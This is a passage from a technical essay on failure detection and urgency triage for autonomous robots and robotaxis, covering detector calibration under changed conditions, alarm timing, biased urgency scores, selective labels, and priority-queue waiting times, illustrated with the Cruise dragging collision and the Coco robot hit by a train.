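| New site, scores rise by 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 44% | 0.2% |
| New site, scores fall by 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.1% | 56% |

Operators soon notice the extra false alarms if scores rise. If scores fall, false alarms nearly stop and the detector may appear to have improved, although it now misses more than half of the failures. A false-alarm rate far below α should therefore worry an engineer as much as one far above it. Engineers can't tell from AUROC that the threshold has stopped working, because AUROC is 0.98 in all three rows, as failed runs still score higher than successful ones by the same amount.

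Lee and Har found something similar. They set thresholds on 50 successful runs under ordinary conditions, with α = 0.05, and kept them unchanged for 6,000 runs in the altered versions of LIBERO. When the objects in one group of tasks looked different, FIPER's entropy measure still had an AUROC of 0.848, but its balanced accuracy was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Their own method did best overall, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.760. Lee and Har state that the conformal guarantee covers only successful runs under the original conditions.

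They also trained a real arm to put a green cup in a box and tested the detectors with a black cup. RND, one of the weakest methods in simulation, had the highest balanced accuracy at 0.908, compared with 0.825 for their own method. An unfamiliar image may have been a better sign of failure here than across varied scenes because the test had only one task and one changed object. There were only 20 failed runs, but the reversal is a reason not to choose a detector from simulated averages alone.

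Engineers can try to prepare a failure detector for changed conditions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added distracting objects, cluttered the background and reworded instructions, then ran the policies again. They used the new runs to train SAFE's probe and calibrate its threshold. The tests on a real Franka arm included further changes, such as new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

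They report F1 averaged over nine values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

| Policy and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Flagging every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in every setting. With π0 on the real arm, however, software that flagged every run would have scored higher than either. Such software would be useless in practice, but it would score well on F1 here because about 58 percent of the test runs failed and F1 doesn't count successful runs that were correctly left unflagged. Still, SAFE's score of 0.41 suggests that it missed most failures at many of the thresholds.

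Rajaprakash and colleagues also report that SAFECAST separated failed from successful runs better than SAFE, with a ROC-AUC of 0.38 against 0.26 for π0 on the real arm. They calculated these figures only from the thresholds they tried, so they are not comparable with the AUROC values in other studies. The calibration data for that policy were limited to 14 successful runs under ordinary conditions and 9 under altered ones.

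Mixing conditions in the calibration set does not restore the guarantee at a new site. If the mixture matches future use exactly, the false alarm rate averages 5 percent, but it could be 1 percent in ordinary conditions and 9 percent in altered ones. If the robot meets something outside the mixture, there is no guarantee. SAFECAST is a sensible way to prepare for changes that engineers can predict, but a silent failure may come from a change they did not anticipate.

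### Tests on real arms and unfamiliar tasks

Liu and colleagues made one of the broadest recent comparisons. They used a real robot with two arms and three cameras, running π0.5, and did 40 test runs on each of three tasks. They ran all the detectors on the same recorded runs. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over five values of α from 0.05 to 0.25.

| Detector | Main data used | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking cubes |
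|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Successive plans | 0.613 | 0.721 | 0.546 |
| RND | Distance from successful runs | 0.664 | 0.721 | 0.695 |
| FIPER | Novelty and spread of plans | 0.513 | 0.759 | 0.800 |
| SAFE | Policy's internal state | 0.688 | 0.892 | 0.681 |
| ReAP | Current image and predicted result | 0.713 | 0.900 | 0.800 |

No detector did well on all three tasks. FIPER ranged from close to chance on the cloth task to tied for first on the cube task. The policy failed at stacking plates about a quarter of the time, so the test probably contained around ten failures. Catching one more failure would raise a detector's balanced accuracy by about five points, so ReAP's lead over SAFE on that task is meaningless.

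Foresight's main advantage was on long tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested it on BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of simulated household jobs in which successful runs averaged 8,557 steps. They report a balanced accuracy of 0.78 for Foresight, compared with 0.64 for the best alternative. The difference in AUROC was much smaller (0.76 and 0.72). They reported each method at the α that gave it the best balanced accuracy, so a company that had to choose α beforehand should expect somewhat worse results.

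A robot sent to a new workplace will meet tasks that were not in the detector's training data. Park and colleagues tested detectors on such tasks using a real xArm 6 with π0.5. Their probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.966 on familiar cube tasks to 0.914 on unfamiliar ones, while SAFE's fell from 0.992 to 0.797. In simulated tests with π0.5 on another benchmark, VLABench, their probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.856 to 0.713. These averages use α values of 0.15 to 0.25, which would allow many more false alarms than the 5 percent in the worked example.

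Liu and colleagues found weaker results on unfamiliar tasks. With OpenVLA on three LIBERO tasks excluded from training, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.592 to 0.677 across six detectors, including their own. They calibrated the thresholds on successful runs of these tasks, so detection would probably be less accurate for a robot starting an unfamiliar task without that calibration.

Ma and colleagues trained detectors on three LIBERO tasks and tested them on the other seven. Their own detector had an AUROC of 0.82 for whole runs with π0. With OpenVLA, all the detectors were close to guessing, and the best had an AUROC of 0.585. SAFE had an AUROC of 0.545, whereas Park and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy of 0.775 for SAFE on unfamiliar OpenVLA tasks from the same benchmark.

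These are different measures, but a gap this large needs an explanation. Ma and colleagues had only 90 training runs, which may account for much of the gap, and the choice of unfamiliar tasks could also matter. SAFE's results differ more from one study to another than they do from the leading method's results within some of the studies. Each team also found that its own detector did best on its main measure in most of its simulated tests. The evidence supports the claim that several detectors beat guessing on known tasks, but does not yet establish which is best.

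### How early the alarm comes

A correct alarm may still come too late to be useful, so Liu and colleagues compared alarm times with the start of each failure, which a vision-language model estimated from video. The table gives their results for π0 on LIBERO, with 60 failed and 90 successful runs. The share of successful runs wrongly flagged is calculated from their other figures. Diff-DAgger scores the policy's uncertainty with the same error measure used to train the policy.

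| Detector | Failures caught | Successful runs wrongly flagged | Average alarm time, as a share of run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | 99% | 93% | 12.0% before failure began |
| STAC | 94% | 78% | 7.6% before |
| ReAP | 78% | 5% | 4.5% before |
| SAFE | 84% | 11% | 1.9% after |
| RND | 84% | 9% | 4.4% after |
| FIPER | 85% | 12% | 17.7% after |

Diff-DAgger's early warnings are nearly useless because it flagged almost every run, whether or not anything was wrong. An alarm in a failed run counts as correct even if it came long before the failure and was unrelated to it, so lead time is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate. ReAP was the only detector in the table that gave early warnings on average without many false alarms, but it also missed the most failures.

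Failed runs lasted 535 steps, so ReAP's average lead was about 24 steps with π0 and about 43 with OpenVLA. At 20 steps a second, an assumed but plausible rate, these leads are 1.2 and 2.2 seconds. That is enough time for software to stop an arm but hardly enough for a remote operator to respond, given that Waymo describes its average response time as a matter of seconds. An operator may have longer in practice, since a missed grasp can be harmless for a while. But some alarms gave less warning than the average, and the average leaves out failures that never set off an alarm.

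A detector can have high accuracy and still raise alarms late. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, a version of SAFE trained with a simple failure label had a balanced accuracy of 0.797 on OpenVLA, higher than ReAP's 0.770. But its average alarm came 93 percent of the way through the run, counting each missed failure as an alarm at the end, so it was mostly identifying failures that were almost over.

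Ma and colleagues had people mark the start of each failure frame by frame. At the α that gave the highest accuracy, their detector's alarms came slightly before the average start of failure on unfamiliar tasks. This is encouraging, especially because people made the labels, but the researchers used the test results to identify that α. The operator of a working fleet would have to choose α without knowing which value would do best.

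### Good separation in hindsight, too many warnings in use

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, tested whether a detector that is good at telling failures from successes after the fact also gives usable warnings. They ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO tasks, 20 times each, and then repeated the runs with a black rectangle covering part of the camera image. The rectangle reduced successes from 57 to 17 out of 100. They then tested whether a simple probe of one internal layer could distinguish the 15 steps before a failure from earlier steps in the same run.

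The probe did this with an AUROC of 0.972, while a measure of disagreement between actions was no better than guessing, at 0.496. Mahato and Ren then set a warning threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from runs with an unaltered image. On those same runs, the probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run, even though the warnings were active for only 2.63 percent of the time.

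The two results are compatible because they measure different things. AUROC compares one step before a failure with one ordinary step. A run contains hundreds of ordinary steps, and each is another chance for the score to cross the threshold. Mahato and Ren set their threshold on individual steps, which did not limit the number of warnings in a whole run. A conformal threshold based on each run's highest score would produce fewer warnings, but it would be higher and might miss more failures. They did not test how many more it would miss.

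Some of the warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43 of its 100 ordinary runs even without the rectangle. Still, one warning is enough to call an operator, so a run doesn't need three. The warning rate could also be worse on new runs, because Mahato and Ren used the same runs to set the threshold and count the warnings.

The AUROC of 0.972 is probably too favourable as well. The training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise those particular runs. The same probe's AUROC fell to 0.689 when the camera image shifted from side to side instead of having a rectangle over it. Changing the image's colours caused no failures in 100 runs, so those runs could not show how well the probe detects failures.

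## Urgency scores that rate a danger as routine

A robot that does ask for help may still wait too long if the triage software gives its request a low urgency score. A useful score has to reflect how likely harm is if nobody helps, how bad it would be and how soon it would happen. A simple formula that combines all three is:

score = p × S ÷ T

Here p is the probability of harm without help, S is the severity of that harm from 0 to 100, and T is the number of minutes before it happens. The table compares an everyday request with a dangerous one, first with correct inputs and then with one input wrong.

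| Request (all figures assumed) | Probability of harm | Severity | Minutes left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot blocking a lane | 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Dangerous request, inputs correct | 0.40 | 50 | 2 | 10.0 |
| Same request, probability too low | 0.02 | 50 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Same request, severity too low | 0.40 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Same request, time left too long | 0.40 | 50 | 40 | 0.5 |

The formula multiplies and divides its inputs, so a 20-fold error in any one of them puts the danger below the blocked lane in the ranking, even if the other two are correct.

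Software can misjudge how likely a danger is by failing to predict what a nearby car or person will do. It can also detect a hazard but underrate its severity. According to *Waymo's robotaxi problem is getting harder to ignore*, a Dallas Express column that relays a Reuters report, Waymo's flooded-lane recall followed one such case in April 2026. An empty car in San Antonio slowed down for standing water, then drove on into a flood that swept it into a creek. This was a driving decision, not a triage score, but a score based on the same judgement would also have been low.

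The time left before harm is hard to estimate because it often depends on other people. Some software measures a different deadline, such as earlier work by Zheng and colleagues, mentioned by Hoque and colleagues, that ranks mobile robots by the estimated time until they stop. This helps keep robots busy, but a robot that can run for several more minutes may be seconds from hitting someone. Fleet-DAgger's C.U.R. ranking doesn't measure severity, so it counts a harmless fall as much as a fall onto a person.

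### What companies have proposed

Patent documents show what companies have considered, though not necessarily what they use. *Remote operation queueing for autonomous vehicles* (Mertens, 2024), a patent held by Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, describes a queue that ranks a fleet's requests and matches them with available operators. In a later Zoox application, each vehicle gets an "urgency metric" based on the probability that it will touch something nearby, according to Prosecution Insights' *Vehicle Prioritization*, which reproduces the US patent examiner's review. Other possible inputs include the passengers, the traffic, the time of day, the type of fault and the vehicle's position on the road.

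The probability of contact depends on paths that the vehicle predicts from its sensor data. If the vehicle fails to detect a cyclist, it can't predict hitting the cyclist, so the same failure that endangers the cyclist also gives the request a low score. Sending the score to a separate computer for ranking doesn't correct it.

Zoox's method also considers how long each task will take an operator. Suppose one request causes 2 units of harm for every minute it waits and takes 10 minutes to resolve, while another causes 1 unit a minute and takes 1 minute. Answering the long request first causes 10 units of harm, because the short one waits for 10 minutes. Answering the short one first causes 2. The less urgent request should therefore go first, provided that harm builds up steadily. But if the long request concerns a car that another vehicle will hit in 30 seconds, answering the short one first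 would delay help until after the collision.

The examiner rejected all 20 of Zoox's claims, partly because a person could in principle do the calculation mentally. This objection is based on patent law and doesn't show whether the ranking works.

Nuro, which also develops driverless vehicles, has applied to patent a system with two stages. According to Prosecution Insights' *Methods and Apparatus for Prioritizing Supervisory Requests for Autonomous Vehicles*, the software first decides whether a request needs a priority, then puts it in a queue for a person who monitors the vehicle. That person decides whether someone should drive it remotely, and if so the vehicle may join another queue. A dangerous situation could therefore be ranked too low in both queues. The examiner compared Nuro's system with an earlier application by Goldman and colleagues, who suggested ranking requests by the vehicle's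 speed, the number of people on board, the length of the ride and the amount of traffic.

Speed and occupancy are easy to measure and are reasonable guides to the danger facing passengers, but they are worse at indicating danger to anyone outside the car. An empty car moving at walking pace would rank low on both, even with a person trapped underneath.

No company that runs robots appears to have published a test of whether its ranking puts the most dangerous requests first. Companies may not be ranking by danger at all. Motional wants its system to learn how to prioritise requests, and the benefit it mentions is a better ride for passengers. It is also hard to judge a ranking from individual delays. In The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a rider who feared a crash on a highway describes pressing the car's support button and getting no answer until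 the car had left the highway. An outsider can't tell whether a low score, a shortage of operators or a lost connection caused a delay like that.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company then controlled by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over.

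Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined them into one timeline. He advises readers to assume that both documents present the events as favourably to Cruise as possible. The times below are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

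| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car's software stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane 21.5 feet ahead, when immediate braking could still avoid contact |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
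| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a fault mode that slows the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains why the car moved again. After a collision, its software chose between pulling over and staying still based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software classed this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over, which was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. It also failed to identify that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Pulling over therefore offered much less benefit than the software assumed.

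The car had other evidence of what had happened. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. At 3.8 seconds her body resisted the car's movement so strongly that a wheel spun at perhaps 20 mph. The car eventually stopped, but only because the software treated the spinning wheel as a fault in the car's motion. Without that fault, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

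The car sent remote staff a three-second video of the collision within seconds and opened a connection to them, so this was not a silent failure. But the car had begun to pull over a twentieth of a second after stopping, about three seconds before staff were connected. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. Such a wait would have given staff a chance to prevent the dragging, though they might not have taken it.

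The evidence about what the remote staff saw is second-hand. A Cruise employee interviewed them just over a week later and noted that one had seen the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and could see and hear the bumps, while another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not check these accounts, because one of the two declined an interview and the other did not reply. Koopman infers that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. The notes don't quite establish this, because someone could see the impact and the later movement without realising that the pedestrian was under the car.

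People also underrated the collision. About 20 minutes after it happened, Cruise's incident team labelled it "Sev-1", a minor collision, because the remote team had described it that way. The team did not raise it to "Sev-0", a major event with an injury, until about 11:30 p.m., two hours after the crash. About 20 people had joined the response by then, and the company paged up to 200 more because of the new label.

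Cruise's systems correctly marked the full collision video as high priority and processed it before the car's other data, so it was ready at 2:14 a.m. But staff received no notification until all the other data had been uploaded, at 6:28 a.m. An engineer had already told colleagues about the dragging in a message at 3:45 a.m.

Neither investigation describes an urgency score for this collision, and the quick connection suggests a queue was not the problem. Still, triage software that based its severity rating on the car's own classification would have repeated the car's mistake. Goldman's factors would not have corrected the rating, since the car was empty and had never exceeded 19.1 mph. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and stated that, with the update, the car would have stayed still in the October 2 collision.

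### How scores become outdated

Even a car that describes its situation correctly can get an inaccurate urgency score if the triage software was trained on different conditions, a mismatch called distribution shift. Let x be everything the software knows about a request, and let y be 1 if harm would follow without help and 0 otherwise. The software tries to estimate P(y = 1 | x), the probability of harm given x. Distribution shift can make that estimate wrong in three ways.

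**New surroundings.** The robot meets values of x that were rare or absent in the training data. On the July 4 weekend in 2026, at least two Waymo cars in San Francisco drove over lit fireworks, and one car caught fire, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Lit fireworks were just as dangerous to cars before that weekend, but software trained on ordinary evenings would have had little basis for estimating the danger and might have rated a request about a firework as no more urgent than one about litter.

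The share of requests that are dangerous can change even if the dangerous ones look the same as before. This can happen when robots improve. Suppose a fleet of cars used to send 1,000 requests about blocked lanes, 10 of them dangerous. After an update, the cars resolve 900 of the harmless ones themselves. The remaining 100 requests still include the 10 dangerous ones, so the dangerous share has risen from 1 percent to 10 percent.

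If the remaining harmless requests look like those that disappeared, engineers can correct the old scores with Bayes' rule:

new odds of harm = old odds × (new overall odds ÷ old overall odds)

The overall odds of harm have risen from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11. For a request that used to have a 5 percent chance of harm, the odds rise from 1:19 to 11:19, or about 37 percent. The correction multiplies the odds of every blocked-lane request by the same number, so their order relative to each other stays the same. But without it, the software would rank another kind of request with a 20 percent chance of harm ahead of a blocked-lane request whose true chance is 37 percent.

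The same inputs can carry a different probability of harm when circumstances change. A robotaxi that has stopped in the road without a fault is usually a nuisance. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) reported that a stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance crew during the response to the shooting. An official said the problem was resolved quickly and did not significantly affect patient care. Software that knew only that a car without a fault had stopped would have had no reason to score it higher than on any other night. It would have needed information from outside the car, such as a feed of emergency calls.

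Engineers can check whether a robot is in new surroundings by comparing its requests with the training data, as some failure detectors do with camera images. If the number of requests falls suddenly after an update, engineers have reason to check how often dangers occur. If the meaning of the requests has changed, both the requests and their number may still look normal, and then the only sign is that more requests end badly. Engineers therefore need reliable records of outcomes, which are hard to get when operators are helping the robots.

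### How past help hides a danger

Suppose a fleet's records contain 200 similar requests. Operators answered 190 of them quickly, and none ended in harm. They left the other 10 waiting, and 2 of those ended in harm. Software trained to predict harm from all 200 records would learn a rate of 1 percent (2 in 200), even though the rate among requests left waiting was 20 percent (2 in 10).

The two figures answer different questions. The 1 percent is the rate of harm when operators answer nearly all such requests quickly:

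0.95 × 0% + 0.05 × 20% = 1%

Triage software needs the rate of harm when a request waits, because it decides which requests can wait. The 1 percent figure is low because operators used to treat these requests as urgent, so software that uses it will rank them as routine.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It arises when a past decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. For example, a court can find out whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases that defendant. The robot records are more misleading than missing data would be, because they list "no harm" for each of the 190 answered requests, and that outcome reflects the effect of the help.

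The 20 percent figure is not reliable either. With only ten cases, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 56 percent. The ten may also differ from the other 190. If operators left them waiting because they looked mild, the others were probably more dangerous, and 20 percent is too low. If the ten waited because a storm had disabled many robots at once, the storm may also have made them unusually dangerous, which would make 20 percent too high for ordinary days.

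Without further assumptions, the records show only that the rate for all 200 is between 1 and 96 percent. It would be 1 percent if none of the 190 would have ended in harm without help, and 96 percent (192 in 200) if all of them would have.

Companies whose robots propose their own plans, as Motional's cars do, could narrow this range by recording which plans the operator changed. Suppose operators approved the robot's plan in 150 of the 190 answered cases and replaced it in 40. If the robots would have carried out the same plans unaided, the 150 approved cases would still have ended without harm, and only the outcomes of the other 40 would be unknown. The rate of harm without help would then be between 2 and 42 in 200, or 1 to 21 percent. This method doesn't work for robots that would have stayed where they were until someone answered, because approval of a plan doesn't measure the danger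 of waiting.

Retraining on recent records may make the ranking swing back and forth. After training on records with a 1 percent rate of harm, the software might leave 100 of the next 200 requests waiting. If 20 percent of those 100 end in harm, the recorded rate for all 200 will rise to 10 percent. After the next retraining, the software moves these requests up, operators again answer them quickly, and the recorded rate falls, which may lead the software to rank them as routine again. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the older records and including how long each request waited, so that the software doesn't treat a quick rescue as proof of safety.

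### Emergency calls for sleeping riders

Raising the score of every uncertain request would reduce these errors but cause more false alarms. When a robotaxi rider doesn't respond at the end of a trip, remote staff try to wake the rider through the car's speakers and look through its interior cameras. If that fails, company rules often require a call to 911. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, and only about 3 percent, or about three calls, led to someone being taken to hospital, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025.

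If a remote worker can't tell whether a rider is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Roger Patterson, a commander with the local ambulance service, told the city council that these calls were "very resource-heavy". People following a rule made the calls, so they are not evidence about triage software, but they show what happens when responders assume the worst about an uncertain signal.

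Whether the calls are worthwhile depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that the rider needs a hospital, M the harm of leaving such a rider without help, and F the cost of an unnecessary call. Calling reduces expected harm when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

With p at 3 percent, M has to be more than about 32 times F. Most people would probably accept that ratio for a possible heart attack. But an unnecessary call can sometimes do significant harm, because a crew attending a sleeping rider may be needed by someone else. A better way to tell whether a rider is breathing would allow fewer calls without missing more emergencies.

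The 3 percent figure is more trustworthy in one respect than the 1 percent in the example of 200 requests. Paramedics examine the rider, so a harmless outcome usually means the rider was well, not that help had removed the danger. But the figure covers only riders for whom somebody called 911, so it does not show how many ill riders remote staff mistook for sleeping ones. A trip to hospital is also only a rough measure of danger.

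Vague signals also deserve attention even when real emergencies are rare. Fortune (2025) reported that a rider was giving birth in a Waymo car in San Francisco in December 2025 when the company's support team detected "unusual activity", called her and alerted 911.

Cruise's staff also called 911 for riders who did not respond. Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of* describes three such calls within a couple of months during the company's San Francisco trials, all for riders who turned out to be dozing. But Koopman found no indication that anyone at Cruise called 911 for the pedestrian under its car. A bystander called two minutes after the collision. Koopman recommends that remote staff call emergency services whenever they have any reason to believe that a collision may have injured someone. The call would then not depend on how severe the car or the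 incident team had rated the collision.

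## Low-priority requests that become dangerous while they wait

A request can become dangerous before an operator is free, even if its urgency was scored correctly. The risk depends partly on how long low-ranked requests wait. Under the simplest queueing rule, they may wait a long time while operators answer urgent requests almost at once.

### Why the lowest class waits longest

Under strict priority, triage software sorts requests into classes, and an operator who finishes a task always takes the next one from the highest class that has a request waiting. A routine request therefore waits behind every urgent request, including any that arrive while it waits. If urgent requests keep coming, the routine request can wait indefinitely, which computer scientists call starvation.

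Cobham worked out the average waits in 1954, and Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020), in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads*, apply his result to hospitals. Take one operator who never interrupts a task, and two classes of request that arrive at random. The load, ρ, is the share of the operator's time that all the requests take up, and ρ_high is the share that urgent ones take up. W0 is the average time left on the operator's current task when a new request arrives. The average waits before an operator answers are:

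W_high = W0 ÷ (1 − ρ_high)

W_low = W0 ÷ ((1 − ρ_high)(1 − ρ))

An urgent request waits for the current task to end and for the urgent requests ahead of it, which take ρ_high × W_high on average. This gives W_high = W0 + ρ_high × W_high, which rearranges to the first formula. A routine request waits for the current task, for everything ahead of it in both classes, and for the urgent requests that arrive during its wait, which take another ρ_high × W_low. Adding these times and solving for W_low gives the second formula.

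Suppose task lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute, so most tasks are short and a few are long. W0 in minutes then equals ρ. If 12 urgent requests arrive every hour, ρ_high is 0.2. The table shows the effect of more frequent routine requests.

| Routine requests an hour | Total load | Average urgent wait | Average routine wait | Routine requests that wait over 15 minutes |
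|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.9 min | 2.9 min | 2% |
| 42 | 0.90 | 1.1 min | 11.3 min | 27% |
| 45 | 0.95 | 1.2 min | 23.8 min | 52% |

From the first row to the last, the routine wait grows eightfold while the urgent wait grows by 19 seconds. A manager whose dashboard showed only urgent waits would hardly see a change. Even if requests arrived faster than the operator could answer them and the routine queue grew without limit, the average urgent wait would not exceed 1.25 minutes.

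Routine requests wait a long time only partly because urgent ones overtake them. If the operator answered everything in order of arrival, the average wait at a load of 0.95 would be 19 minutes, so strict priority adds 4.8 minutes for routine requests. It adds much more when urgent requests are common. If they took up 70% of the operator's time and the total load stayed at 0.95, the average routine wait would be 63 minutes.

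Companies where many operators share a queue would have shorter waits at the same load. But if urgent and routine tasks take equally long, routine requests still wait 1 ÷ (1 − ρ) times as long as urgent ones, where ρ is the load. That is about 3 times as long at a load of 0.70 and 20 times as long at 0.95.

The longer a harmless request waits, the more likely it is to become dangerous. If each waiting routine request had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming dangerous every minute, then at a load of 0.70, about 2 requests a day would become dangerous before the operator reached them. At a load of 0.95, about 26 would, even though the fleet sends only 50% more routine requests.

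### How danger grows during a wait

The chance of harm isn't usually the same in every minute. Let h(t) be the hazard rate, the chance of harm per minute after t minutes of waiting if no harm has happened yet. The probability of harm by time t is:

1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

Some hazards grow with time, such as the danger to a person trapped in a hot car. If the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by 0.001 each minute, the chance of harm is 1.2 percent after 5 minutes and 18 percent after 20, so quadrupling the wait multiplies the risk by about fifteen. A draining battery, by contrast, may cause no trouble for 20 minutes and then cut off the robot's motors, cameras and connection all at once. Software can forecast either hazard if it has the relevant temperature or battery reading.

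Where a robot stops can matter more than how long it waits. A delivery robot with a dead motor may stand safely in a car park all afternoon, but on a rail crossing it is in danger from the moment it stops. If trains pass every half hour and the robot stops at a random moment, the chance that one arrives within 15 minutes is 50 percent. Train drivers often can't prevent the collision. The NTSB describes a crash in which the crew of a Brightline passenger train learned that an SUV had stopped on a crossing. They blew the horn and began an emergency stop, but the train hit the SUV and killed the two people in it.

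Outside events can also make a request urgent even when nothing about the robot has changed, as with the Waymo car that blocked an ambulance crew in Austin and the cars that stood idle during the San Francisco blackout.

### The Coco robot on the Miami rail tracks

At about 8 p.m. on January 15, 2026, a Brightline train in Miami destroyed a delivery robot belonging to Coco Robotics. Guillermo Dapelo, who filmed the collision, said the robot had been stuck on the tracks for roughly 15 minutes, according to Fox Business' *SEE IT*. In Fox 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026), he says that an Uber Eats delivery worker had called the company to say where the robot was, and that the train approached "within a matter of minutes". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026) lists no injuries.

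Carl Hansen, a vice president at Coco, told Fox Business that the robot had suffered "a rare hardware failure while crossing railroad tracks". He said that "human safety pilots" monitor the company's robots in real time. Coco's robots had worked in Miami for more than a year and had crossed those tracks several times a day.

The public record does not show whether the robot alerted anyone, or how Coco's software ranked an alert if it received one. The robot may have failed silently, perhaps because the fault also cut its connection. It may have sent a request that the software treated as an ordinary breakdown. Or an operator may have seen the danger immediately but been unable to move the robot because its wheels no longer worked. Better ranking would have helped mainly in the second case. Hansen's statement about monitoring doesn't settle this, because he did not say how many robots each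 person watches or whether anyone was watching this one.

The evidence about timing is also weak. The 15-minute figure is one bystander's estimate, and he was describing a call that somebody else made. NDTV's *Food Delivery Robot Stuck On Tracks Demolished By Train In Miami* reported his figure as "at least 15 minutes", apparently without a new witness. If the call came near the end of the wait, Coco had only a few minutes to act on it. An alert sent when the robot first stopped would have given the company most of the 15 minutes.

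*Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (Knese, 2026), a local television report, describes a collision in Fort Lauderdale on a Friday. It is probably about the Miami collision on Thursday, January 15, with the wrong city and day. The report does not name the robot's owner or the crossing, and Coco's own statement is about Miami. Patronis (2026), a Florida congressman who wrote to the NTSB about the danger two weeks later, mentioned only the Miami collision. A second robot could have been hit a day later about 25 miles away, but somebody would probably have mentioned it.

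Patronis asked whether the NTSB was investigating. Lassen (2026) reports in *Congressman wants answers on train-vs.-delivery-robot incident* that the railway magazine *Trains* asked the agency the same question. The NTSB does not appear to have published an answer, so Hansen's brief explanation is the only public account of the cause.

### Priority that rises with waiting time

A common remedy for starvation is ageing, in which a request gains priority the longer it waits. *Machine learning-based patient selection in an emergency department* (2022) describes a hospital version, in which patients gain priority points at a constant rate that depends on their class. A patient with a less serious condition can therefore eventually overtake a more serious case that arrived later.

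Kleinrock derived the average waits. Let r be the rate at which routine requests gain priority, as a fraction of the urgent rate, let ρ_low be the routine load, and let W_F = W0 ÷ (1 − ρ) be the average wait if the operator answers everything in order of arrival. For two classes with equally long tasks:

W_low = W_F ÷ (1 − ρ_high(1 − r))

W_high = W_F − ρ_low(1 − r) × W_low

When r is 0, these formulas reduce to Cobham's, and when r is 1, they describe a first-come, first-served queue. The table gives waits in minutes, using the same one-minute tasks and urgent load of 0.2 as before.

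| Routine ageing rate, r | Urgent wait, load 0.70 | Routine wait, load 0.70 | Urgent wait, load 0.95 | Routine wait, load 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict priority) | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 23.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 23.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 22.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 11.1 | 21.1 |
| 1 (order of arrival) | 2.3 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 19.0 |

At a load of 0.70, ageing delays urgent requests only slightly, but routine requests hardly need it. At 0.95, the delay to urgent requests outweighs the benefit to routine ones. With r at 0.1, the average urgent wait nearly triples, while the average routine wait falls by only 35 seconds.

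The reason is a conservation law, which Bilodeau and Stanford (2020), in *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue*, also use. When the order of service doesn't depend on how long each task will take, changing the order leaves this sum the same:

ρ_high × W_high + ρ_low × W_low

At a total load of 0.95, routine requests contribute 0.75 and urgent ones 0.2, so taking one minute off the average routine wait adds 3.75 minutes to the average urgent wait. The trade-off is better for a fleet whose requests are mostly urgent. If the urgent load were 0.7 and the total still 0.95, setting r to 0.1 would take 12 minutes off the routine wait and add about 4 to the urgent one.

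Adding capacity or preventing requests works much better than reordering them. Reducing routine requests from 45 an hour to 42 cuts the average routine wait from 23.8 minutes to 11.3 and slightly shortens the urgent wait.

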